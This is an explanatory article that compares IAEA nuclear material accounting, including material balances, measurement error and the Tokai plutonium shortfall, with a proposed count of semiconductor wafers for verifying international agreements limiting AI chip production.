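# Nuclear material accounting and semiconductor wafers: what a wafer count can and cannot verify

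## How nuclear material accounting works, and how a wafer account would copy it

Nuclear material accounting is the bookkeeping of plutonium, uranium and thorium. The operator of a nuclear plant records what comes in and what goes out, and periodically measures the stock on site to check it against the records. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material is used peacefully, check the operator's figures with their own measurements. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has accepted such inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970.

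A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in advanced plants, on which a factory makes many computer chips at once. The chips that train and run AI systems are made this way, and so are the processors in phones. Governments may agree to limit AI development, and because the largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, researchers have proposed verifying such limits through the hardware. That works only if no party is making chips the others don't know about. A chip factory takes in blank wafers and sends out finished ones, so an inspector could in principle check the balance of wafers there, much as the IAEA does for plutonium.

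### The material balance

Any account needs a boundary and a period. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the standard definitions of both. The boundary is that of a material balance area, a space for which someone can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. A fuel factory may have several such areas, with separate books for the hall where workers handle loose powder and the hall where they assemble sealed fuel rods. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that the account records what enters and leaves the step without following the material through it. Chip companies would presumably want the same option.

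The period runs from one physical stock-taking to the next, commonly about a year, and each closing stock becomes the next opening stock. At the end of it the operator works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. "Receipts" covers every increase, including plutonium produced in reactor fuel, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including measured waste and material lost to radioactive decay. MUF is positive when material appears to be missing and negative when there appears to be more than expected.

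A hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 390 kg (including waste), and measures 107 kg on site at the end of the year. According to its books, it should have 110 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

How much concern material unaccounted for (MUF) should cause depends on the material's form. At most reactors, the fuel stays inside assemblies, and inspectors can count them, identify them and check that they are intact. This is called item accounting. The MUF should be exactly zero, and any other figure indicates a problem, perhaps only a clerical error, that somebody has to investigate. Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle gas, powder and solution, so they need bulk accounting. The IAEA expects a non-zero MUF at these plants even when nobody has taken anything, because scales and chemical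 assays are imprecise and some material stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators mostly estimate the amount from models.

### Error, amount and deadline

The plutonium plant is a bulk plant, so its 3 kg needs a statistical test. Suppose that each of the four figures in the balance has a standard error of 1 kg and that the errors are independent. Independent errors add as squares, and the uncertainty of the whole balance, which the IAEA writes as sigma-MUF, comes to √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 kg. That is half a per cent of the year's receipts, in line with the relative uncertainty the IAEA expects when a plutonium fabrication plant closes its balance. (The expected figures for other types of processing plant run from 0.2 per cent for enrichment to 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing.)

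If nothing is missing, MUF should fall within two sigma of zero about 95 per cent of the time and within three sigma about 99.7 per cent. A MUF of 3 kg is one and a half sigma, so it sets off no alarm, but that doesn't prove the 3 kg are still in the building. Measurement errors in real plants are also more complicated than in this example. A badly calibrated scale adds the same error to every weighing, so repeating the weighing doesn't reduce it.

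An inspector can judge whether a 2 kg uncertainty is good enough by comparing it with the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. The current value for plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the readily fissionable isotope, the value is 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which would need more processing first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures differ from critical masses because they allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture.

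Inspectors also have to detect a loss in time. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Pure plutonium compounds would take one to three weeks, plutonium still inside spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three months to a year. A yearly balance is too slow for the first three, so inspectors also make interim checks for the abrupt theft of a whole significant quantity. The balance over the full period can reveal gradual theft.

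If someone takes 8 kg from the invented plant over the year, MUF will centre on 8 kg instead of zero. With a sigma of 2 kg and an alarm set at two sigma, or 4 kg, the inspector catches the loss about 98 times in 100. The same alarm would also go off at an honest plant about one year in twenty. Moving it to three sigma makes false alarms rare, but detection falls to about 84 per cent. If the measurement error doubles, sigma becomes 4 kg, the two-sigma alarm moves up to 8 kg, and the inspector misses the theft half the time. Error in kilograms tends to grow with the amount a plant handles, so a loss of this size is hardest to detect at the largest plants.

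All of that assumes truthful records. An operator could instead remove 8 kg and go on listing it as stock, in which case the declared balance looks fine and only a measurement of the actual containers will expose the theft. Inspectors measure a random sample. If there are N containers, a thief would have to empty at least D of them, and the inspector accepts a probability β of missing every one, the IAEA's formula for the sample size is:

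n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose the plant lists its 107 kg as 107 cans of 1 kg each. If a thief steals 8 kg by emptying eight cans, the inspector has to measure 27 cans chosen at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. A thief who instead took a few grams from every can would force the inspector to use much more precise instruments. Seals and cameras cover some of the gaps between visits.

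One reason people want to copy this system is its record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. That is a good record for half a century, although the finding rests on the absence of such cases from a wide range of sources, which is weaker evidence than a positive check. The failures Baker did find involved plants that states had never declared. Inspectors working under the earlier rules repeatedly missed these plants, and a material balance cannot cover them.

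### From blank disc to AI chip

A specialist supplier grows a cylinder of very pure silicon, slices it into wafers and polishes them. The blank wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, where releasing one into production is called a wafer start. An advanced processor takes more than 1,000 process steps to make, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from Averroes, a vendor of inspection technology.

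Most of those steps belong to a cycle that the fab repeats layer by layer. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film using a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. Other machines then etch, deposit or alter material where the pattern allows. Together, the masks form a mask set, which prints one chip design. With a different mask set, the same machines and blank wafers produce a different chip.

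A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "5 nm". Smaller numbers mean newer generations that fit more transistors into a given area, though the names stopped matching any physical dimension long ago. Leading AI chips and phone processors both come from advanced nodes. A single node can include several process technologies that don't substitute for one another. The OECD gives the example of a company with a power-management chip on one kind of 40 nm process, which will get little use out of another factory's 40 nm process set up for radio chips.

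Many companies that design advanced chips own no fabs and send their designs to a foundry, a company that runs fabs to make other companies' chips. According to the explanatory notes to *Article VI*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. A foundry serves many customers, so wafers for an AI chip and wafers for a phone can pass through the same building in the same week.

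After the last layer is added, the fab or a test house touches probes to each die, the circuitry for one chip, to test whether it works. The share that works is the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 45 pass, the yield is 75 per cent. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies.

A working die still has to be packaged before it becomes an AI chip, and most leading designs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Two or three companies dominate the supply of HBM, which they make on their own wafers. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and HBM into one part, often at another site. In an interview for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, the executive John Kibarian recalled that everything used to happen at the wafer fab, followed by simple final testing. Manufacturers now test at many more points because packages combine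 several dies. After the final test, the finished part goes to the chip's designer or a server maker, and then to the buyer of computing power.

### The wafer account

An inspector who wanted a material balance for a fab could draw the boundary at the factory wall and count wafers from the moment workers release them until they leave, still whole, for cutting and packaging. The account would read:

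wafer starts = finished wafers + scrapped wafers + change in wafers still in process

The last term matters because an advanced wafer spends months in the fab, so the fab holds several times as many wafers as it finishes in a week. Rearranging the terms gives the nuclear equation with new labels. Opening stock becomes the wafers in process at the start of the month, receipts become starts, shipments become finished plus scrapped wafers, and closing stock becomes the wafers in process at the end of the month.

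Take an invented fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and has 60,000 in process when the month opens. It finishes 18,500 and scraps 400. A count on the last day finds 61,100 in process, which is 1,100 more than before. The account balances, since 18,500 + 400 + 1,100 = 20,000. Beside the plutonium plant it looks like this:

| | Plutonium plant, one year | Fab, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 60,000 wafers in process |
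| Receipts | 400 kg | 20,000 wafer starts |
| Shipments | 390 kg | 18,500 finished + 400 scrapped |
| Book inventory | 110 kg | 61,100 wafers |
| Closing stock, as measured or counted | 107 kg | 61,100 wafers |
| Unaccounted for | 3 kg (sigma 2 kg) | 0 wafers |

The zero at the bottom right is what the IAEA would expect of an account of items that can be counted individually, as wafers can. Fabs mark wafers with identification codes and track them by computer from machine to machine, because they need to know which wafer went through which tool when something goes wrong. If the closing count had been 61,060, forty wafers would be missing, and the inspector wouldn't need to calculate a sigma. The fab's own records ought to show which forty and which machine last handled them. A missing 3 kg of plutonium powder can't be traced this way, because powder isn't made up of individually marked items.

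The IAEA's sampling method would also work for wafers, and the sample could be small. Suppose a fab had removed 500 wafers but left them on the books as work in process. With N = 61,100 wafers listed and D = 500 missing, the IAEA's formula gives a sample of 281. If an inspector picked 281 wafers at random from the fab's list and asked to see them, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the fab could not produce at least one.

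Scrap is the weak point in a wafer account. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as measured waste, that an operator can adjust to bring a balance to a convenient figure if inspectors don't verify them. The 400 scrapped wafers in the invented month could be used the same way. The account balances whether the fab destroyed them or secretly shipped them as good wafers, so unless somebody sees them destroyed, an inspector has only the fab's word. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with waste drums and deal with it by measuring the drums, so this seems to be a practical difficulty more than a flaw in the idea.

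The wafer account is arguably better bookkeeping than the bulk-material accounts at the most sensitive nuclear plants, because it has almost no measurement error.

### What the published proposals ask for

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements do not call for a wafer balance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want governments to track AI chips from fabrication to the end of their working lives. They doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres, whereas fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They also think the international community would probably have to treat those chips about as seriously as nuclear material. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, also recommends tracking chips ahead of data centres. The draft treaty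 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would likewise begin monitoring at fabrication.

Baker's proposal comes closest to nuclear accounting. States would declare the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international body. They would also declare the machines that make such chips. Instruments and inspections at the fabs would back up the declarations. However, the accounts would list finished chips and machines rather than wafers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit fabs to establish how many chips they make and of what kind, but it does not set out a balance that would have to close.

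Other work starts at a later stage. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) discuss how to check whether chips that have left the factory are where the exporter said they would be, who is using them and for what. They focus on American export controls but suggest that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, and describes layers of checks on the chips, in equipment outside them and among the staff. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) offers a taxonomy of verification schemes.

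Wafer counting is a narrower tool that could be part of several of these schemes, and there is a decent argument for including it. An account of finished chips begins when someone registers a chip, so if a fab never registers one, inspectors have no record showing that it is missing. A wafer account begins earlier, with the blank disc, before anyone has had to declare what it will become. Inspectors would have to rely on this count more than nuclear inspectors rely on theirs, because uranium enrichment releases telltale particles that can be detected some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

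The value of a count depends on what inspectors can infer from it about how the material was used. The IAEA draws conclusions about use each year. For 2024, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it concluded that the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had "remained in peaceful activities". The agency doesn't base such conclusions on material balances alone. Before it concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it also looks for signs of undeclared material and undeclared work. But for the plutonium inside a declared plant, the balance provides most of the evidence, because making a weapon from that plutonium would require removing it, and if all of it is still there, nobody has done so.

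A verifier who uses the same arithmetic for wafers is likely to adopt that reasoning too, and to assume that the fab has made nothing dangerous if wafer starts equal finished wafers plus scrap plus the change in the number of wafers in process.

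## Deciding what to count when silicon itself is harmless

Inspectors can draw conclusions about how plutonium is used from a balanced account because of the material's physical properties. Plutonium is scarce, it takes a large plant to make, it remains a weapons material in nearly any chemical form, and an inspector with a detector can recognise it through the wall of a can. A blank silicon wafer has none of these properties, so a verifier has to decide whether to count wafers at all and, if so, from which point in production.

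### Why an inspector can follow plutonium and uranium

Uranium is fairly common in the ground, but only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235. Separating that isotope takes an industrial plant, because uranium's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so anyone who wants kilograms of it has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium from the fuel.

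Changing plutonium's chemical form does little to remove the danger. The IAEA's glossary defines "direct-use material" as material that could go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. The category includes plutonium metal, plutonium compounds, fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium, and even the plutonium inside spent fuel, but excludes plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238. An inspector can therefore add up plutonium across powders, pellets and solutions and get a meaningful total.

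Inspectors can also check what is in a container without relying on its label. Uranium-235 emits characteristic gamma rays of about 186 kilo-electronvolts, which a detector held against the container can count. Uranium absorbs these gamma rays so strongly that only those from the layer nearest the detector escape a thick sample. The count therefore depends on the enrichment and hardly at all on how much uranium lies behind that layer.

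To measure plutonium, inspectors combine a gamma spectrum, which gives the proportions of the isotopes, with a neutron count, which gives the amount. Plutonium-240, which is always present in plutonium from reactors, splits spontaneously and emits roughly 1,000 neutrons per second per gram. The neutrons from each split arrive almost together, so the counter can distinguish them from stray neutrons.

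Take one of the 1 kg cans in the invented plutonium plant, and suppose the gamma spectrum shows that 24 per cent of the plutonium is plutonium-240. A full can holds 240 g of that isotope and should emit about 240,000 neutrons a second. If a thief replaced half the powder with something inert, the spectrum would still show 24 per cent, but the neutron count would fall by about half. (A real calculation also allows for other isotopes and for extra fissions that the neutrons cause.)

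Inspectors use swipe samples to check what has passed through a plant. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, and laboratories pick out single particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure their isotopes. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5 per cent, a particle enriched to 60 per cent needs explaining. The explanation may be innocent, such as contaminated second-hand equipment, so inspectors investigate further before drawing a conclusion.

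These measurements matter a great deal at an enrichment plant, where a balance alone would prove very little. Suppose an invented plant takes in 5,000 kg of natural uranium and could run in either of two ways:

| | Power-reactor fuel | Weapons material |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 5,000 kg, with 35 kg of uranium-235 | 5,000 kg, with 35 kg of uranium-235 |
| Product | 625 kg at 4 per cent, with 25 kg of uranium-235 | 28 kg at 90 per cent, with 25 kg of uranium-235 |
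| Leftover uranium | 4,375 kg, with 10 kg of uranium-235 | 4,972 kg, with 10 kg of uranium-235 |

Both accounts balance, in total uranium and in uranium-235, but the run on the right has produced a full significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The accounts balance because the plant only concentrated the uranium-235 already present. An operator could list the product under a false description, but a gamma measurement of the container would show that the description was false.

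So nuclear accounting can already handle a dangerous property that appears during processing while the total amount of material stays the same, because that property can still be measured in the material afterwards.

### The same tests on a wafer

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by mass. Wafers require extremely pure silicon, which a fairly small group of companies can produce, but they produce a lot of it. According to SEMI (2026), suppliers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon wafers in 2025, for $11.4 billion. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so this was equivalent to roughly 118 million 300 mm wafers at about $96 each. The true price of a 300 mm wafer will differ somewhat because the total includes smaller sizes.

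Shipments have grown since. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) reports 3,756 million square inches for the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 34 million 300 mm wafers, or more than 370,000 a day. The hypothetical fab from the previous section, with 60,000 wafer starts a quarter, would use less than 0.2 per cent of that supply.

The grade of a blank wafer gives a little information about what it will be used for. SEMI links AI demand to epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of crystal grown on the surface and are used for advanced processors, and to polished wafers, which are used for HBM. An inspector who saw a fab buying only one grade could perhaps rule out some products. But a phone processor and an AI processor made on the same process can start from the same epitaxial wafer, and the fab doesn't have to choose between them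 until production begins.

Market categories don't help much either. In the announcement that Evertiq covered, the chairman of SEMI's silicon manufacturers' group said that AI-related demand now extended to power devices, which handle electricity, and photonics, which handle light. Advanced packaging and wafer bonding also use 300 mm wafers. A verifier who added up all the silicon sold because of AI would count a good deal that never becomes an AI processor.

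A blank wafer also has no equivalent of the 186 kilo-electronvolt gamma ray. Instruments can measure its diameter, flatness and electrical properties, but these describe its grade, and no measurement can reveal what design will be printed on it. Once the fab has printed a design, the pattern is evidence of the wafer's purpose, but reading it means inspecting the design, which raises secrecy problems. Swipe samples would be little use, because fabs use largely the same silicon, metals and process chemicals for phone chips as for AI chips.

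Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium would be an emergency wherever it turned up, whereas five hundred stolen blank wafers would be worth about $48,000 at the 2025 average price, and the thief would still need an advanced fab to use them. The greater danger is that a fab's own operator prints AI chips on wafers that remain accounted for.

The IAEA distinguishes diversion from misuse. Under its comprehensive agreements, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes. Misuse means undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared plant. The IAEA's example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium, and takes it out again. A wafer balance is good at detecting diversion, but it alone provides little evidence about misuse, which is the larger concern for AI chips.

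### Nuclear accounting doesn't start with the ore

Uranium ore is not much use to a bomb-maker, and nuclear inspectors don't try to account for every tonne of it. They begin full accounting partway through the process, and chip verifiers could do the same with silicon.

The rule is in INFCIRC/153 (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the 1972 document that sets out what a non-nuclear-weapon state's agreement with the IAEA should contain. Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34, a state must report the quantity and composition of uranium or thorium that it exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state or imports, unless the trade is for specifically non-nuclear purposes. For exports, it must also report the destination. Full accounting begins once processing has made the material pure enough, and given it the right make-up, to be turned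 into fuel or enriched, and the material moves on to the next step.

The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that many states have accepted, requires more information about mines, concentration plants and stocks of less pure material, but it doesn't require detailed accounting for them.

The IAEA has changed its interpretation of the rule, according to a 2015 article on the Stimson Center's website. It originally set the starting point at the output of conversion plants, which make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. In 2003 it moved the starting point to an earlier product, purified uranyl nitrate. As a result, safeguards at Canada's Blind River refinery began when workers added drums of uranium concentrate, or yellowcake, to the production line. Tens of thousands of other drums stored there remained outside full accounting.

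By 2015 the agency was considering moving the starting point again, to cover yellowcake pure enough to go into fuel without conversion. Some suppliers had begun advertising such a product, and several states had exploited weak controls on ore and yellowcake to acquire uranium. The Stimson Center article predicted that member states would contest the change. A starting point for chips would presumably cause similar disputes, since any change in technology could make it too late or too broad.

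This precedent supports counting wafers. Natural uranium hexafluoride can't fuel a bomb, and most of it is used to make fuel for power stations, so full accounting begins while the material is still harmless and its likely use is peaceful. A verifier who starts counting wafers before anyone knows whether they will hold phone chips or AI chips is doing what the IAEA has done with uranium for decades.

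After the starting point, however, nuclear inspectors treat different material differently. INFCIRC/153 tells the agency to concentrate on the stages where people handle material that could readily become a weapon, and to keep checks on other material to a minimum. For some purposes inspectors also use a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

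effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × enrichment²

A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent counts as 0.9² = 0.81 effective kilograms. At 4 per cent enrichment it counts as 0.0016, so one effective kilogram takes 625 kg. Natural uranium has a fixed factor of 0.0001, so one effective kilogram takes ten tonnes, which is also the most natural uranium a state can ask the agency to exempt from safeguards.

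The reactor fuel from one run at the invented enrichment plant comes to one effective kilogram and the weapons material from the other to about 22, although each contains 25 kg of uranium-235. A wafer account could similarly give almost no weight to a blank wafer and much more to one carrying an AI design. But the nuclear weights depend on enrichment, which inspectors can measure for themselves, while someone would have to establish a wafer's design before giving it a weight.

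### Where the starting point would lie in a fab

Paragraph 34 is awkward to apply literally to wafers because a blank wafer already has the composition and purity it needs to enter chip production. Full accounting would therefore start at the silicon supplier and include every wafer for cars, sensors and washing machines. Purity is a useful filter for uranium because most uranium of that purity goes to the nuclear industry, but pure silicon goes into nearly everything electronic.

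It would be better to count wafer starts on advanced processes. This leaves out most of the world's silicon, and the count takes place before the fab has made anything that an operator could hide. Wafer suppliers could also report their sales to advanced fabs, much as states report trade in yellowcake. If suppliers reported delivering more wafers than the fab reported starting, after allowing for changes in stock, an inspector would have a reason to ask questions.

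A process node is a less stable boundary than chemical purity, though. Some fabs have made 7 nm-class chips on older lithography machines by printing a single layer in several passes. If designers could build good AI systems from many chips made on older processes, the accounting would have to start further upstream and could include many more wafers.

Later in production, the lithography machine projects a pattern onto the light-sensitive film on the wafer. The fab can still strip the film and begin the layer again, but once it has etched the pattern into the wafer, it generally can't turn the wafer into an unrelated chip. Some related designs share their lower layers and differ only in the wiring above, so the fab can choose between those later. Etching is probably the nearest equivalent in a fab to enriching uranium, because it gives the wafer a particular use.

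It would also let a verifier drop some wafers from the account. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards end when the agency determines that material has been used up, has become too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or is practically impossible to recover. Similarly, a wafer etched with a phone processor can no longer be used to make AI chips, so the verifier could release it once someone had confirmed that the design was for a phone.

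An older set of IAEA rules, in the same collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, covers conversion and fabrication plants that handle both safeguarded and unsafeguarded material. The state has to tell the agency in advance when the plant will process the safeguarded batches, so that inspectors can be there. This arrangement would suit a fab that made AI chips for two weeks a year. At a busy foundry, wafers for many customers spend months moving through the same machines, so AI wafers might be in the building every day, and inspectors would need to follow individual batches.

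### Comparing the things a verifier could count

Wafers are only one possible unit to count. The table compares seven, in roughly the order they appear in production. The ratings are judgements that assume an inspector has access to the relevant site.

| Unit | Scarcity | Ease of counting | Closeness to an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Low; over 100 million a year in 300 mm equivalents | Easy at a supplier's loading dock | Remote; most kinds of chip remain possible |
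| Mask sets | High; often one per design, plus spares | Easy if the fab declares them all | Close to the design, but no guide to quantity |
| Advanced-node wafer starts | High; only a few plants | Easy; wafers carry codes | Moderate; phone chips share the process |
| Lithography exposures | High on the newest machines | Easy, if inspectors can trust the machine logs | Moderate, or close if the log identifies the mask |
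| Good dies | High for large AI designs | Harder; depends on the fab's test results | Close |
| HBM stacks | High; two or three main makers | Fairly easy at those makers | Close, though other processors use HBM |
| Packaged AI chips | High | Easy once each has an identifier | Closest |

Mask sets and lithography exposures are weak units separately but much better together. A fab can use one mask set for a single test wafer or for many thousands of wafers, so the number of sets is almost useless for estimating output. Exposures rise with output, but their total doesn't show which products they were for. If each wafer in the invented fab needs 70 passes through a lithography machine, 20,000 starts a month will eventually require 1.4 million passes. A fab that prints some layers in several passes would need more for the same number of wafers.

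Each lithography pass uses a particular mask. If the machine logs show that the mask for one layer of a certain AI design printed 3,000 wafers last month, then about 3,000 wafers are committed to that design, or slightly fewer if the fab stripped and reprinted some of them. This method is almost as convenient as counting blank wafers, and it also shows which design the wafers are for. It depends on honest logs and on knowing which masks belong to AI designs, and neither is easy to guarantee.

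Good dies are closer to the finished product, but the operator has more influence over the count. In the earlier example of a wafer with 60 large dies, 45 passed the test. A fab that reported 40 could keep five working dies from every wafer without changing the wafer balance. An inspector could ask to see the rejects or observe the testing, but "good" is partly a commercial judgement. Manufacturers often sell chips with a few faulty sections as cheaper models, so a die that fails as one product may work as another.

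An account of processor wafers does not cover HBM stacks or packaging, so they provide a separate check on how many AI chips a group of wafers could have become.

Packaged chips are closest to the activity that governments want to limit, so they are the obvious thing to count if everyone declares them, though a manufacturer can leave a chip off the list. A wafer start is harder to leave out, but at that stage the inspector has little information about what the wafer is for. Every unit in the table has this trade-off, so it is more promising to count at two or three stages and check that the numbers are consistent.

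### What the published comparisons conclude

Baker compares verification of AI agreements with nuclear verification. The similarities include equipment with both legitimate and prohibited uses, secrets that inspections might expose, rules that bind companies as well as governments, and the possibility that a determined state will try to cheat. Baker also lists verified accounting, but gives high-end AI chips as the counterpart to uranium and doesn't mention silicon in the comparison.

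That choice fits the physical differences between the two materials. Baker lists purchases of manufacturing materials as one of several checks for whether a fab is under-reporting its output, alongside instruments on the machines or their power supply and permanent monitoring at the factory exits. Blank wafer purchases would be supporting evidence in such a scheme.

Baker lists supply chain concentration as a difference that favours chips, since production of high-end chips is less widely spread than uranium deposits and nuclear facilities. For a verifier, the scarcity of factories can partly make up for the lack of a scarce material. This strengthens the case for counting wafers at advanced fabs, but not for counting blank wafers in general.

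Another difference on Baker's list would remain even with a perfect count. Inspectors might need to detect a violation from limited access to source code, hardware or AI models, which has no obvious precedent in nuclear arms control. A packaged AI chip is the closest unit in the table, yet its owner can use it for permitted or prohibited work. Baker leaves open how much equipment inspectors would have to cover and whether they could verify compliance without learning valuable secrets.

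In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and found that many depend on measurements of nuclear material. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail and rates a shared database of public information, which involves no physical measurement, as the most feasible for AI. Voluntary reporting by AI developers falls in the middle, and the physical inventory listing, the itemised record that goes into a material balance, gets a low rating.

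This low rating is weaker evidence against a wafer count than it looks. Krawec's inventory lists hardware in data centres, including processors, memory and cooling systems, and its rating is low because no international body has the power to demand one. A wafer account would face the same political obstacle, but governments could remove it by signing a treaty. The nuclear listing also has to state the material's type, quantity, location and form. A fab could easily report the quantity and location of its blank wafers, but the only type it could report is "silicon".

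Both comparisons also leave open how precise the count has to be. Baker wants chip accounts good enough to detect "very large numbers" of secret or altered chips, but doesn't specify how many that is.

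## Setting the number of wafers that would matter

A material balance can reveal a loss only if the loss is larger than the error in the balance. Nuclear inspectors have long had an agreed figure for the loss that matters, but at the biggest plants they inspect, the error is about ten times that figure. A wafer count would have almost no error, but someone would first have to decide how many missing wafers would matter, and that number changes with each new chip.

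### The error at large plutonium plants

A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and extracts the plutonium. Inspectors count the fuel assemblies that arrive and the containers in the product store (item accounting), but for the chemical process in between they depend on tank volumes and laboratory samples (bulk accounting), according to Japan's atomic energy research agency (JAEA, 2006).

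Counting the fuel assemblies that arrive at a reprocessing plant doesn't establish how much plutonium they contain. The only figure at that point comes from reactor calculations. The first measurement comes after the fuel has dissolved, from a sample of the solution and its volume in a calibrated tank. An article in the IAEA Bulletin calls reprocessing plants unique in having an input that is harder to account for than the output.

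The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* gives 1 to 2 per cent of the measured amount as an example of the error in such results, so the error in kilograms grows with the size of the plant. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes three plants of very different sizes: Karlsruhe in Germany, which produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, and Tokai and Rokkasho in Japan, which have capacities of about 100 and 800 tonnes of fuel a year. At full operation, Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to Katsuta and Suzuki. That is still a design figure, and the industry association JAIF reports that Japan recovered no additional plutonium from reprocessing in 2025.

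With a 1 per cent error at each plant, the annual balances would look like this:

| Plant | Plutonium per year | 1 per cent error | Error in significant quantities (8 kg) | Loss that inspectors would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 0.4 | 10 kg |
| Tokai | about 700 kg | 7 kg | 0.9 | 23 kg |
| Rokkasho | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 | 263 kg |

"Probably" in the last column means 95 times in 100. To limit false alarms to one honest year in twenty, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 sigma. For them to catch a theft 95 per cent of the time, the amount stolen has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 sigma, for a total of 3.29 sigma. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 estimate of 246 kg for Rokkasho, which Marvin Miller of MIT calculated with the same formula.

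Stealing 8 kg from Rokkasho over a year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent, so the annual balance is close to useless against a theft of that size. This is why the IAEA's guide for reprocessing plants suggests additional measures, such as monitoring the operator's process and making unannounced inspections.

### Missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since 1977, a shortfall of more than 25 significant quantities. By April officials had cut the figure to 59 kg, as The Japan Times reported in *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

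Strictly speaking, both figures were shipper-receiver differences, not material unaccounted for (MUF). A shipper-receiver difference compares the power stations' calculation of what they sent with the plant's first measurement of what arrived. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), explains the change. The largest part, 106 kg, was in liquid waste. Workers had washed the filters that clean the dissolved fuel, and the washings had carried plutonium into the waste tanks by a route that bypassed the measuring tank. Another 29 kg had decayed in storage before anyone measured it, and 12 kg had stuck to the fuel's metal cladding.

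The ministry judged the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9 per cent of all the plutonium processed, to be reasonable given errors in the measurements and calculations. The IAEA endorsed the revised figures, but Lyman questioned how officials had obtained such precise numbers for waste and cladding, which are both hard to measure.

*Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (UN News) reports that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the waste. By 1998 the results had shown that the operator's declarations were wrong, and the ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. Because 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, that confidence has to rest largely on seals, cameras and inspections.

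Lyman describes a similar problem at a plutonium fuel factory on the same site, where powder had stuck inside the equipment. By 1994 the factory's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment to bring the MUF below 10 kg.

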